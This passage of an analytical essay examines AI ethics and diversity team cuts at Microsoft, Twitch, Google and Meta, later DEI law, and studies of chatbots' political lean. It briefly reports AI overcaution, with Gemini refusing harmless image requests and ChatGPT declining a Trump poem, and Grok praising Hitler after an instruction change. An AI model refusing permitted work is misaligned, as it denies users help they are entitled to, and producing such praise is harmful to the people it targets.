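The office still seems to rank high in the company. Smith and Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the whole programme and meets quarterly, and responsible AI leaders also report to a committee of the board. Below that level, Microsoft may have placed the office in a larger group by 2025. Hutson and Crampton (2025) jointly introduced that year's report in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which Teresa Hutson signed as a corporate vice-president of the Trusted Technology Group. However, a shared signature doesn't establish who reports to whom, and Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone.

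Montgomery described pressure to ship from two executives in 2022, and Scott was one of them. He already co-chaired the council when Crampton wrote her defence. He is well placed to delay a product if he becomes convinced that it is dangerous, but a vice-president with doubts about a launch has to raise them in front of someone who may be demanding it. Having Smith as the other chair reduces this problem but does not remove it. Microsoft also updated its whistleblowing policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees another way to raise them.

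Staffing is harder to check than structure because the governance chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports describe posts and committees without saying how many people fill them. The workload has grown. The office's sensitive uses team has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, almost a quarter of which arrived in the year to June 2026. To keep up with generative AI products in general, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Like Meta's questionnaire, this process is weak because it relies on the product team's own description of its work. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, and its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions training for thousands of engineers and product managers, which should help them recognise risks when they answer the questions.

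Bing Image Creator now incorporates Microsoft's own model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft says the developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the model's key risks. Imitation of living artists is not among them, though Microsoft may deal with it separately. The company has published a summary of the previous version's training data, in line with new rules in California and the European Union. Artists can therefore find out a little more than they could in 2022 about what goes into such a model, but the summary doesn't protect a painter whose name someone types into a prompt.

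### Twitch

Twitch cut its ethics team in the same month as Microsoft, but it was not rushing to release a chatbot, and the evidence points more clearly to financial reasons. It had set up a responsible AI team in 2022 to examine its algorithms. At TwitchCon, the company's conference, the team's product manager urged streamers to fill in demographic surveys so that Twitch could look for discrimination in its recommendations, according to Prasashan.

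Twitch cut about 400 of its 2,500 employees in March 2023, as part of 9,000 new layoffs at Amazon. Dan Clancy had been Twitch's chief executive for four days when he announced the cuts on 20 March, as Subscription Insider notes. He blamed disappointing growth in users and revenue. In *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls*, Liao lists responsible AI among the teams affected, along with marketing, customer support, and trust and safety.

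Twitch removed about 15 per cent of the staff who monitored abuse, according to former employees cited in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). That is close to the cut across the company. The ethics team lost all its members, but it had only a handful, and a manager who needs to save 16 per cent may find it simpler to close a small new team than to keep most of it.

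Twitch made all the teams working on AI products responsible for addressing bias, according to a person familiar with the decision quoted in an article carried by Creatori di Futuro. Twitch declined to comment. The change would be more convincing if the company had kept the people who already knew how to do the work. A former member of the ethics team said that Twitch had moved colleagues who worked on bias as part of other jobs to different topics. Those colleagues were the obvious people to help the product teams.

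Making every team responsible also has a technical weakness when several systems affect the same person. Suppose one model picks 500 channels that a viewer might like, and a second chooses which of them to put on the front page. If each model makes streamers from one group 5 per cent less likely to get through, those streamers get nearly 10 per cent less exposure. Each team might decide that a 5 per cent gap is too small to worry about. To find the combined effect, somebody would have to follow streamers through both systems and compare the results with the answers to the demographic surveys.

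## Diversity programmes: what was cut in 2022–2023 and what followed

Much of the diversity work that Google and Meta cut in 2022 and 2023 was for recruiting, and both companies were laying people off at the time. That makes the cuts easier to explain than the closure of ethics teams. It doesn't prove that executives still valued the programmes, and later events give some reason to doubt it. From December 2024, after the law and the politics had changed, several companies openly withdrew from diversity work.

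### The cuts at Google and Meta

The fullest account is a December 2023 CNBC report, which Newsio reproduces in *Tech companies like Google and Meta made cuts to DEI programs*. In 2021 Google announced Early Career Immersion, a scheme to help people from under-represented groups develop their skills. It would replace an older residency for engineers, whose participants had complained about pay. Google decided not to hire a 2023 cohort of software engineers for the scheme, citing an uncertain hiring outlook in correspondence that CNBC saw. It also laid off some of the staff who worked on the scheme.

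Meta's Sourcer Development Program trained people from diverse backgrounds to become technology recruiters. Nearly all of its members, more than 60 people, lost their jobs in November 2022, when Meta laid off over 11,000 employees. (The Washington Examiner's *DEI on the decline in Big Tech* (2023) wrongly puts this in the spring.) Meta had little need for trainee recruiters while it was cutting so many jobs, which is enough to explain the decision.

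The severance terms are harder to explain. The trainees told CNBC (2022) that Meta offered them eight weeks' pay and three months of health cover, although Mark Zuckerberg had promised laid-off staff at least 16 weeks' pay and six months of cover. They said managers had repeatedly assured them that layoffs would not affect their current jobs. Eight more weeks' pay for 60 people would have cost Meta about as much as paying one trainee for nine years, which is negligible for a company of its size. The trainees hoped the lower offer was a clerical mistake and wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives, but had received no reply when CNBC published its story.

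Both companies also dismissed people who ran diversity work. Google cut leaders who worked with its chief diversity officer, Melonie Parker, and Meta cut several diversity managers, some of whom it had hired in 2020. Leaders of Black employee resource groups lost their jobs at both companies. People usually run these groups alongside another job, so a large layoff would include some of them by chance. Even so, the group loses its organiser, and the remaining members may become wary of volunteering.

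Outside organisations lost money too. Some large technology companies reduced their sponsorship of the Grace Hopper conference for women in technology or sent fewer staff. Simone White of Blavity, the media company that runs the AfroTech conference, said some corporate partners had pulled out because their diversity team "doesn't even exist anymore".

Meta told CNBC that its commitment to DEI "remains at the center of who we are as a company". Google said its commitment "has not changed", and mentioned more than $5 million for historically Black colleges and a fund for women who start companies. It did not dispute CNBC's specific findings, but told Essence it was misleading to suggest, by "cherry picking examples", that it was giving diversity work a lower priority. Google had a point, because a list of cuts will make almost any company look bad in a year of layoffs. But it could have answered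 the charge by publishing what it spent on this work in 2022 and 2023, and its press statements did not include those figures.

### What the job figures measure

CNBC also reported data from the job site Indeed showing that job postings related to DEI were 44 per cent lower by mid-2023 than a year earlier, and 23 per cent lower in November 2023 than in November 2022. The smaller fall in November does not mean that hiring had recovered, because large technology firms had begun layoffs by November 2022 and postings may already have fallen by then.

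According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), all postings on the site fell by 14.8 per cent in the year to mid-January 2024, while those for software developers fell by 44.5 per cent. The months don't match exactly, but diversity specialists seem to have fared worse than the average job seeker and no worse than programmers. The fall in diversity postings therefore doesn't by itself show that technology companies had turned against diversity work.

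A general slump in hiring does not fully explain the fall in postings for diversity jobs. Engelman (2024), in *Conversation Starter*, an analysis for the job site Glassdoor, measured these postings as a share of all postings. The share more than tripled between August 2019 and February 2022, then fell 63 per cent by August 2024, when it was still 18 per cent above its 2019 level.

Companies can cut hiring sharply while keeping most of their existing staff, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found this pattern in diversity roles. It counted about 10,000 new postings for these roles in 2022 and about 1,500 in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which published the figures in October, before the year ended. *Corporate America’s retreat from DEI has eliminated thousands of jobs* (Aspan, 2025) reports that Revelio's count of existing diversity jobs had fallen by only 2,600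 since early 2023, or 13 per cent of a total of more than 20,000.

Revelio Labs' earlier *Cutting Costs at the Expense of Diversity* says that more than 300 diversity professionals "have left" companies with recent layoffs in the previous six months, which would include people who resigned. This figure is often misquoted. In April 2023, for example, the trade body SHRM wrote that companies had laid off more than 300. The number is small, but the median diversity team at these companies had three members, so a few departures could leave a team with no staff.

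### The 90 per cent figure

Devika Brij, a consultant who advises technology companies on diversity, told CNBC that some of her clients had cut their DEI budgets by as much as 90 per cent by the middle of 2023. She did not name the clients or say how many there were. Since 90 per cent was the largest cut, the others could have been much smaller.

Other outlets soon dropped the qualifications. Essence reported that some clients had cut their budgets by 90 per cent, leaving out "as much as". Black Enterprise (2023), citing CNBC, said that companies had cut budgets for "external DEI groups" by up to 90 per cent, which would mean outside organisations rather than the clients' own programmes. Fox Business' *Google, Meta, other tech giants slash DEI-related jobs, resource groups in 2023* went furthest, stating in its subheading that large technology companies had "cut DEI groups as much as 90%"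 and had trimmed diversity roles by over 40 per cent. The second claim presented Indeed's figure for the fall in job advertisements as a fall in jobs. The article itself reported both figures more accurately, but many people read only the headline and subheading.

There is no good evidence that Google or Meta cut its diversity budget by anything like 90 per cent in 2023. Supporters of diversity work could use the exaggerated claim to argue that companies had broken their promises, and opponents to argue that the programmes were collapsing.

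### Diversity staff compared with other staff

The best evidence that diversity staff fared worse than others is another Revelio analysis, which McGirt (2023) described that February in *Companies are disproportionately cutting diversity roles*. At more than 600 companies that had laid people off, 33 per cent of diversity staff left, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else. The Washington Times (2023) gives the period as December 2021 to December 2022.

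Revelio's figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rely on jobs classified from public data and mix layoffs with resignations. Target, one of the companies on Revelio's list, replied that it had not cut its core diversity team. A year later, Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, said in UNLEASH's *Revelio Labs* (2024) that turnover in diversity teams had as much to do with people choosing to leave as with layoffs. Many felt they couldn't make the difference they had hoped to. Companies were replacing some of those who left, so the teams shrank by less than the number of departures suggests.

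Engineers and salespeople are also a poor comparison for diversity specialists, who mostly work in human resources, the department that companies cut first when they stop hiring. In *How much have 2022 layoffs affected engineers vs. other departments?*, Lerner examined 36 technology companies that had laid people off by August 2022. Nearly half of their recruiters and other human resources staff lost their jobs, compared with 10 per cent of engineers. Her figures are rough, since laid-off workers chose whether to add their names to the lists she used, and the companies did not include Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. However, Revelio's Reyhan Ayas also told Business Insider (2023) that the early technology layoffs had disproportionately affected recruiters and human resources staff.

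Comparisons within human resources still suggest that diversity staff did worse. BritCham Singapore's *The Rise and Fall of the Chief Diversity Officer*, a reposted feature from 2023, cites an estimate by Live Data Technologies that chief diversity officers had 40 per cent higher turnover than their human resources counterparts. Lightcast, another labour market firm, told HR Dive that diversity professionals stayed in their posts for less time than other human resources staff. Only 36 per cent of people who were diversity managers or directors between 2020 and 2022 still held the same role in July 2024.

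Diversity staff probably left faster than their closest colleagues, but it is less clear that companies laid them off faster. Many had joined during the hiring boom after George Floyd's murder, and Ayas pointed out that layoffs often follow a "last in, first out" rule. A fairer test would compare diversity staff with other human resources staff who joined the same company in the same year. If the gap remained, it would suggest that executives had singled out diversity work.

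### From university admissions to federal contracts

On 29 June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering race in admissions. The ruling came after most of the cuts at Google and Meta, so it cannot have been their main cause, though it probably made companies more reluctant to rebuild what they had cut.

The ruling did not directly apply to private employers. The law firm Covington (2023) explained that the Court had applied the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. That amendment binds government bodies, while Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers educational institutions that receive federal money (Law and the Workplace, 2023). Title VII of the act governs employment. It already barred employers from rejecting somebody because of race, although two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson*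 (1987), had allowed some voluntary plans to correct imbalances in a workforce.

Two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, responded to the decision in different but compatible ways. The chair, Charlotte Burrows, said within hours that it "does not address employer efforts" to build diverse workforces, and that programmes offering equal opportunity to workers of all backgrounds remained lawful (EEOC, 2023). Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner who later became chair, called the decision a "wake-up call" for employers, according to Fox News' *EEOC commissioner responds to Supreme Court ruling against race-based college admissions*. A company that only advertised its jobs more widely faced little legal risk, but one that reserved places for certain groups had been taking a legal risk even before the ruling and could now expect more lawsuits.

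The government greatly raised that risk in 2025. On his second day in office, President Trump signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). It revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people from groups that had faced discrimination. Contractors now had to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. They also had to agree that obeying that law was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This matters because under the False Claims Act the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that lied about something material. The order also told each agency to identify up to nine large companies, foundations, universities or other bodies for possible investigation.

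The order did not make any lawful programme illegal. But it did not list forbidden practices, so a company had to decide whether, for example, a mentoring scheme aimed at Black engineers was safe. Guessing wrong could hurt the company far more than closing the scheme. Companies without government contracts also had reason to worry. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that white, male or heterosexual workers need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim, as Bloomberg Tax's *EEOC Head Lauds New Supreme Court Ruling as Agency Targets DEI* (2025) reported.

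### The open withdrawals of 2025

Amazon halted some of its diversity programmes in December 2024, and Meta ended its own in January 2025, shortly before Trump's inauguration. Google dropped its diversity hiring targets in February. It said that, "as a federal contractor", it was evaluating changes required by recent court decisions and executive orders (Fortune, 2025).

The legal explanation fits Google better than Amazon or Meta, which both acted before the order existed, though their lawyers may have expected something similar. The companies may also have wanted good relations with the new president, or been glad of an excuse to end programmes they no longer believed in. The timing fits all of these motives. Google's 2020 promises were also about to fall due. Besides its leadership target, it had said it would more than double the number of Black employees in less senior jobs by 2025.

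Verizon, a telecommunications company, is a more direct example of the government's leverage. In May 2025, while seeking the Federal Communications Commission's approval for a $20 billion merger, Verizon promised the agency that the company's human resources department would have no team or individual role focused on DEI, as Aspan reported.

Some of the retreat was a change of vocabulary. Stoller's *‘DEI’ as a dirty word* (2025) reported that use of the term in the main filings of the largest American public companies fell by 68 per cent in a year. Meta's former chief diversity officer took charge of "accessibility and engagement". Several workplace experts told Aspan that companies were mostly changing the language while keeping the aims. The hiring data suggest otherwise, because job postings that mentioned "belonging", "culture" or "social impact" had also fallen well below their 2022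 level.

Not every company gave way. Costco and Delta Air Lines publicly defended their programmes, and shareholders in Apple and Levi's rejected proposals against DEI.

### Contractors and the EEOC in 2026

A second order made the contractors' position clearer and riskier. The Federal Register's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) contains a clause, dated 26 March, that agencies must put in their contracts. The contractor promises not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and must make its subcontractors accept the clause too. The order defines such activities as disparate treatment (treating people differently) based on race or ethnicity, according to the National Law Review's *DEI in the Crosshairs* (2026). An agency can cancel a contract over a breach and bar the company from future ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

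The law firm Littler notes that the order covers access to training, mentoring, leadership programmes, clubs and associations. Much of what diversity departments do is on that list. A leadership course that admits only Black employees would clearly break the rule. An employee resource group that anyone can join probably would not, though a cautious lawyer might check who receives mentoring through it.

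Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued over the order in June, as Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal* reported. On 14 October a federal judge in Maryland refused to block it (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The judge found that the order's challengers had not shown that it was likely to violate free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The decision is not a final ruling on whether the order is lawful, but contractors must comply with the order in the meantime.

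The EEOC has also reversed its position. On 30 June 2026 it withdrew guidelines, first issued in 1979, on how employers could use affirmative action lawfully. Its enforcement plan up to 2029 singles out job advertisements that encourage particular groups to apply (HR Dive, 2026). This extends well beyond quotas to a practice that many employers thought was the safest part of diversity work. The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democrat, replied that Title VII still applied, and cited the *Weber* and *Johnson* decisions. The agency cannot overturn those decisions, but an employer that relied on them might still have to defend itself in court.

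Randi Hyatt, a lawyer who represents employers, advised companies to keep their lawful programmes and make sure that none selected people by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Meta's recruiting scheme might have met that test, because it belonged to a wider programme for people with unusual professional backgrounds, and a company can select people who have no degree without asking about race.

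### Whether the programmes were fair

The 2025 order accused DEI programmes of creating an "identity-based spoils system" that shut hardworking people out because of their race or sex. Jeffrey Siminoff, who ran diversity programmes at Morgan Stanley, Apple and Twitter, told Aspan that the work improved workplaces without taking "anything away from anyone". The programmes differed too much for either description to fit them all.

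Suppose a company has ten internships and 100 applicants from the universities it usually visits. If it also visits historically Black universities and attracts 50 more equally good applicants, each of the original 100 sees their chance fall from 10 per cent to about 7. They have lost something, contrary to Siminoff's claim, but they had no right to less competition. If the company instead reserves three of the ten places for Black applicants, it rejects some people because of their race, and the critics' complaint is much stronger. Hiring targets fall somewhere between the two. A manager can meet one by recruiting more widely or by quietly preferring some candidates, and outsiders can't tell which from the published number.

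Some critics also argue that diversity work drove out competence. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, told the Washington Examiner in December 2023 that technology companies were "starving for well-trained engineers" because they had put DEI first. Yet Revelio estimated that software engineers made up nearly 20 per cent of that year's technology layoffs, against 14 per cent of employees, and postings for software developers had fallen sharply. Companies can lay off many engineers and still lack good ones, but Schneider's remark included no evidence that they did, or that diversity programmes were to blame.

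People in the field have made more damaging criticisms of its results. Joelle Emerson, who runs the workplace consultancy Paradigm, said that companies often spent too much on initiatives without "a measurable impact" while neglecting basics such as fair promotion. Dani Monroe, a former chief diversity officer at a hospital group, said that some companies had given the job to unqualified people because they belonged to an ethnic minority. Participants in Apprenticeships, one of Google's diversity schemes, also complained that they did much the same work as full-time engineers for half the base salary. Google replied that it paid them for learning and training, and reviewed the pay every year.

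Revelio found that companies with diversity teams hired larger shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic people. This is weak evidence that the teams caused the difference, since a company that already wanted a more varied workforce would be more likely to create a team. It would help to compare hiring at companies after they closed their teams with hiring at similar companies that kept them. Simon argued that executives had expected results too quickly from a small team that could not change who was training to become an engineer. That is fair, but it also means that many of the promises companies made in 2020 were unrealistic from the start.

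### Whether a more varied workforce builds less biased AI

Supporters often defend diversity programmes as a way to make better products, as well as a matter of fairness to job applicants. Brenda Wilkerson, who runs AnitaB.org, the organisation behind the Grace Hopper conference, told CNBC that if companies become less inclusive, "the product is not reflective of the users". CNBC gave the example of photo software from Apple and Google that would not search for primates, because the companies feared it might label a person as an animal.

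*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested part of this argument in a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Each had to write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematics test scores from the sort of biographical details found in a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people.

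The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. The first received training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a representative sample. (Employers have this problem when they know how well the people they hired performed but nothing about those they rejected.) The second received representative data. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw. Cowgill and colleagues knew everyone's real test score, so they could measure the errors directly. They also compared the algorithms' predictions for pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

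Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data also led the engineers to work harder, which accounted for a third of its benefit. The study found no evidence that women, minorities, or people with low scores on an implicit bias test wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The technical guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and produced worse algorithms than those who had received only the reminder.

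The engineers' sex did matter in another way. Two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions gave worse results than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two algorithms have errors of equal variance *V*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of their average error is *V*(1 + *r*)/2. To take two invented correlations, averaging removes only 10 per cent of the variance when *r* is 0.8, but 40 per cent when it is 0.2. A mixed team can therefore do better even if its members are individually no better. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that both algorithms share, such as one caused by the same flawed data, and companies rarely ask two engineers to build the same model separately and combine the results.

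This is good evidence against the simple idea that engineers from under-represented groups will write fairer code because of who they are. The evidence is weaker for Black and Latino engineers. They made up only about 5 per cent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference among them.

It also left out the decisions where a varied workforce seems most likely to help. Everybody had the same task and nobody could choose the data, whereas people in a company have to decide what to build, whose data to collect and which groups to test. Gebru's 2018 study of facial recognition mattered because it measured the error rate for dark-skinned women separately. The outsiders who examined Twitter's cropping algorithm tested Arabic script, which the company's own study had not. These cases suggest that people with different experience ask different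 questions. They don't isolate the effect of race or sex, since Twitter's outsiders were also new to the algorithm and competing for a cash prize. Cases in which a varied team noticed nothing unusual also rarely become known.

Even if Wilkerson is right, the cuts of 2022 and 2023 would have affected AI products slowly. Early Career Immersion trained junior engineers, who seldom decide what data a large model learns from, and Meta's trainees were going to be recruiters. The experiment suggests that a company would get quicker results by improving its training data. Ethics teams were responsible for finding problems in that data, and several of the same companies were cutting those teams at the time.

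## The political case against "woke" AI and tech ethics, and the replies

Opponents of ethics and diversity work at technology companies made two main complaints. Elon Musk said progressive values made AI untruthful. The investor Marc Andreessen said tech ethics was part of a campaign against technology. Someone can believe one complaint without the other, and the two need different evidence.

In December 2022, six weeks after Twitter dismissed its ethics team, Musk wrote on the platform that the danger of training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". He was writing about models rather than the team. In April 2023 he promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" of his own, and his company xAI released the chatbot Grok that November. He disliked diversity programmes for another reason, writing in December 2023 that they replaced one kind of discrimination with another.

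Other critics pointed to ChatGPT. In early 2023 users shared pairs of requests that it had treated differently. In the best-known pair, it wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. In another popular example, it said that nobody should utter a racial slur even to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. OpenAI replied in February that it told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group, and that any such biases were "bugs, not features". Such screenshots are weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary and people share the worst ones. But comparing matched requests systematically is a sensible test, and American agencies can now ask companies for the results of such tests.

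### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) made the complaint about speed most clearly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October. He argued that growth depends on technology, that AI can save lives in medicine and on the roads, and that anyone who slows it down therefore causes preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Under the heading "The Enemy", he wrote that society had suffered "a mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names including "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "social responsibility", "risk management" and "existential risk". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

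The manifesto attacks anything "anti-merit", but it does not name diversity programmes or claim that chatbots lean left. It also appeared too late to explain most of the cuts, since Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch had closed their ethics teams by the end of March 2023.

Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths, but his argument applies only to reviews of products that save lives. If an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying it six months for review would lead to about 500 deaths, unless the review found a serious problem. The teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft are best known for their work on a dating filter, a photo-cropping tool and an image generator, and nobody died because these products were unavailable. In medicine, a review may also save lives by finding that a diagnostic model misses a disease in some patients.

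He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, which is a good reason to encourage invention. But a company that bears only a small part of the harm its products cause has too little reason to prevent it, and the manifesto does not address this.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen's case for technology would have been powerful without the list of enemies. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as mainly a political and economic tract. That seems fair, since it contains almost nothing about what ethics or trust and safety staff do.

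### Whether chatbots lean left

Musk's complaint is easier to test. As an argument for cutting staff, it rests on three claims: chatbots lean left, ethics or diversity staff cause the lean, and removing those staff would make a company's chatbot more neutral.

There is good evidence that chatbots lean left on political questionnaires. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 such tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.7 on economic questions, where −10 is left and 10 is right, and −4.2 on social ones, where −10 is libertarian and 10 is authoritarian. Another of the tests, the Nolan Test, placed most of them in the centre. According to *POW* (2025), Rozado found 23 of the 24 models to be left of centre, and an earlier study of his found the same for ChatGPT on 14 of 15 tests. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also found that every model it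 tested was economically left-leaning and socially libertarian.

These questionnaires force chatbots to take sides, which they often avoid in normal use. Rozado added a phrase to each question to prompt the model to choose an answer, and repeated the question up to ten times if it did not. GPT-4 still failed to give a usable answer about a third of the time, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences.

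The results also depend on details that should not matter. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 variations of the test. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position.

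Models' measured political leanings can shift more when the questions concern real decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave models Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with parties. The further right a party was, the less the models' answers matched its positions, with an average correlation of −0.77. When Barmettler then asked the models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, their answers matched two centre parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, most closely, and the Social Democrats and Greens less so. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution than ideology.

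Comparing models with real votes does not always remove the lean, however. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' answers with votes in parliaments and found the models left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties. Switzerland's referendums may be unusual, or the models' answers may depend on party names as well as policies.

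A model's average score can also hide strong positions on individual issues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, then compared them with real politicians, judges and voters. Most models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. A model that scored −8 on one issue and 8 on another would average zero, though neither a liberal nor a conservative would call it neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it assumes an agreed neutral point, which doesn't exist.

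The evidence is even less clear for ordinary tasks. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models by asking them for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from outlets near the political centre, then measuring how closely the summaries resembled left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. GPT was slightly to the left of the other models and Gemini was to the right of them, contrary to Gemini's reputation. For all four models, summaries that scored higher for quality were closer to the left-wing coverage. That could mean the left-wing outlets wrote better reports, or that the measure of quality was itself slanted.

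The critics are right that most chatbots lean left on questionnaires, and users notice it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that people who rated chatbots' answers saw a leftward slant in many of them and preferred neutral ones. This lean seems to have little effect on users' own opinions, at least in the short term. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model. A model told to argue for one side moved people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with a model given no such instruction. The researchers detected no persuasive effect from the uninstructed model. One conversation is a poor guide to years of daily use, but the result suggests that people should worry more about a company or government deliberately steering a model than about its default lean.

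### Where the lean comes from

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and have raters compare the answers it produces. They often use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores the chatbot's answers as it learns. A political lean could come from the text, the examples, the raters or the training method, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) treats its source as an open question.

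Testing models that have only had pretraining is one way to separate its effects from those of post-training. Rozado tested five and didn't find the left-of-centre lean, which would point to post-training as the cause. But these models are bad at answering questions. About 42 per cent of their responses were unusable, and his automated scoring agreed with his own reading only 56 per cent of the time. He called this part of his results inconclusive.

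*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political positions in training data with those of the models. The correlation was high, at 0.88, but it was based on only eight policy issues. If those issues were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out an effect of post-training on the overall lean. If the data score −1, 0 and 1 on three issues, and post-training moves the model two points to the left on each, to −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is still perfect. The study is therefore better evidence about why a model's lean varies between issues than about why it leans left at all.

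Some evidence points to post-training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open-source reward models scored left-wing political statements higher than paired right-wing ones. The gap was wider for larger models, though these also had different training data. By contrast, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' views on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data.

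Both stages probably contribute. Even if post-training were the whole explanation, that would not show that ethics staff were responsible. Engineers usually run the training, and contractors do much of the rating. Ethics staff may write some of the rules that raters follow, so they could have an influence, but nobody has measured it. Diversity staff are an even less likely cause, since their job does not include training models.

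The lean is also too widespread for this explanation to fit well. Rozado's sample included models from the French company Mistral and from Alibaba in China, as well as Grok. These companies did not share an ethics team or a diversity programme with OpenAI or Google, yet nearly all the models in the sample were left of centre. Critics could reply that many smaller developers trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and may have copied its political lean. That would explain some of the similarity, and it would mean that one company's choices had affected many other companies' models. A developer could test the explanation by post-training the same model twice, with and without the rules its ethics staff had written, and comparing the results.

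### Google's image generator

The critics' strongest example comes from Google's Gemini rather than from questionnaires. In February 2024, people who asked it for pictures of popes, Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers from 1943 often got people of races and sexes that made no historical sense. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google then stopped it from producing any pictures of people.

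Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He defended the original aim, saying that Google has users all over the world and that someone who asks for pictures of football players may well want to see different kinds of people.

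This supports the critics' case. Image generators trained on web pictures tend to draw stereotypes, a standard concern of responsible AI, and Google's attempt to correct the problem made its product depict history inaccurately. A system with no correction would probably have drawn the popes accurately. The presidential order of July 2025, which repeats the example without naming Google, attributes the pictures to training that put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. Raghavan's account is similar, but he describes a mistake in applying a reasonable aim.

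Neither account identifies who designed the correction, who tested it, or whether anyone objected. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021, argued in Time magazine that the company had used too little ethics expertise, not too much. She was not a neutral observer, but her argument is plausible. Listing the ways people might use a product, including requests for historical scenes, is basic ethics work, and a tester who tried a few dozen such requests would have found the fault in an afternoon. If Google's ethics staff designed the correction, however, they deserve much of the blame.

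### Whether removing staff would help

There is no good evidence that cutting ethics or diversity staff makes a model more neutral. If a model's political lean comes from web text or raters' preferences, cutting those staff will not remove it.

Rozado shifted models to political positions he had chosen by giving them a modest amount of extra training on politically slanted text. But a company that wants a neutral model also has to measure the model's starting position, decide what counts as neutral and check that the adjustment has not broken something else. Ethics teams knew how to do this kind of work. Twitter's study of political amplification found that the platform's algorithm favoured the right in most countries, which is the sort of evidence that a company needs and a conservative critic might want.

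Grok shows the danger of adjusting a model carelessly. In July 2025 it began praising Adolf Hitler on X. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Google and xAI had opposite political worries but made much the same mistake, because each gave its model a broad instruction without testing it well enough.

### Ethics washing, and who should decide

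Some people on the left had their own reasons not to regret the loss of the teams. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on a European Union expert group writing guidelines for AI, accused industry of ethics washing, which he described as using debates about ethics to distract the public and delay regulation. On this view, an ethics team is worse than useless because it makes a company look responsible while its products stay the same. The public therefore loses little when a company closes its team, and the closure at least makes the company's priorities clear.

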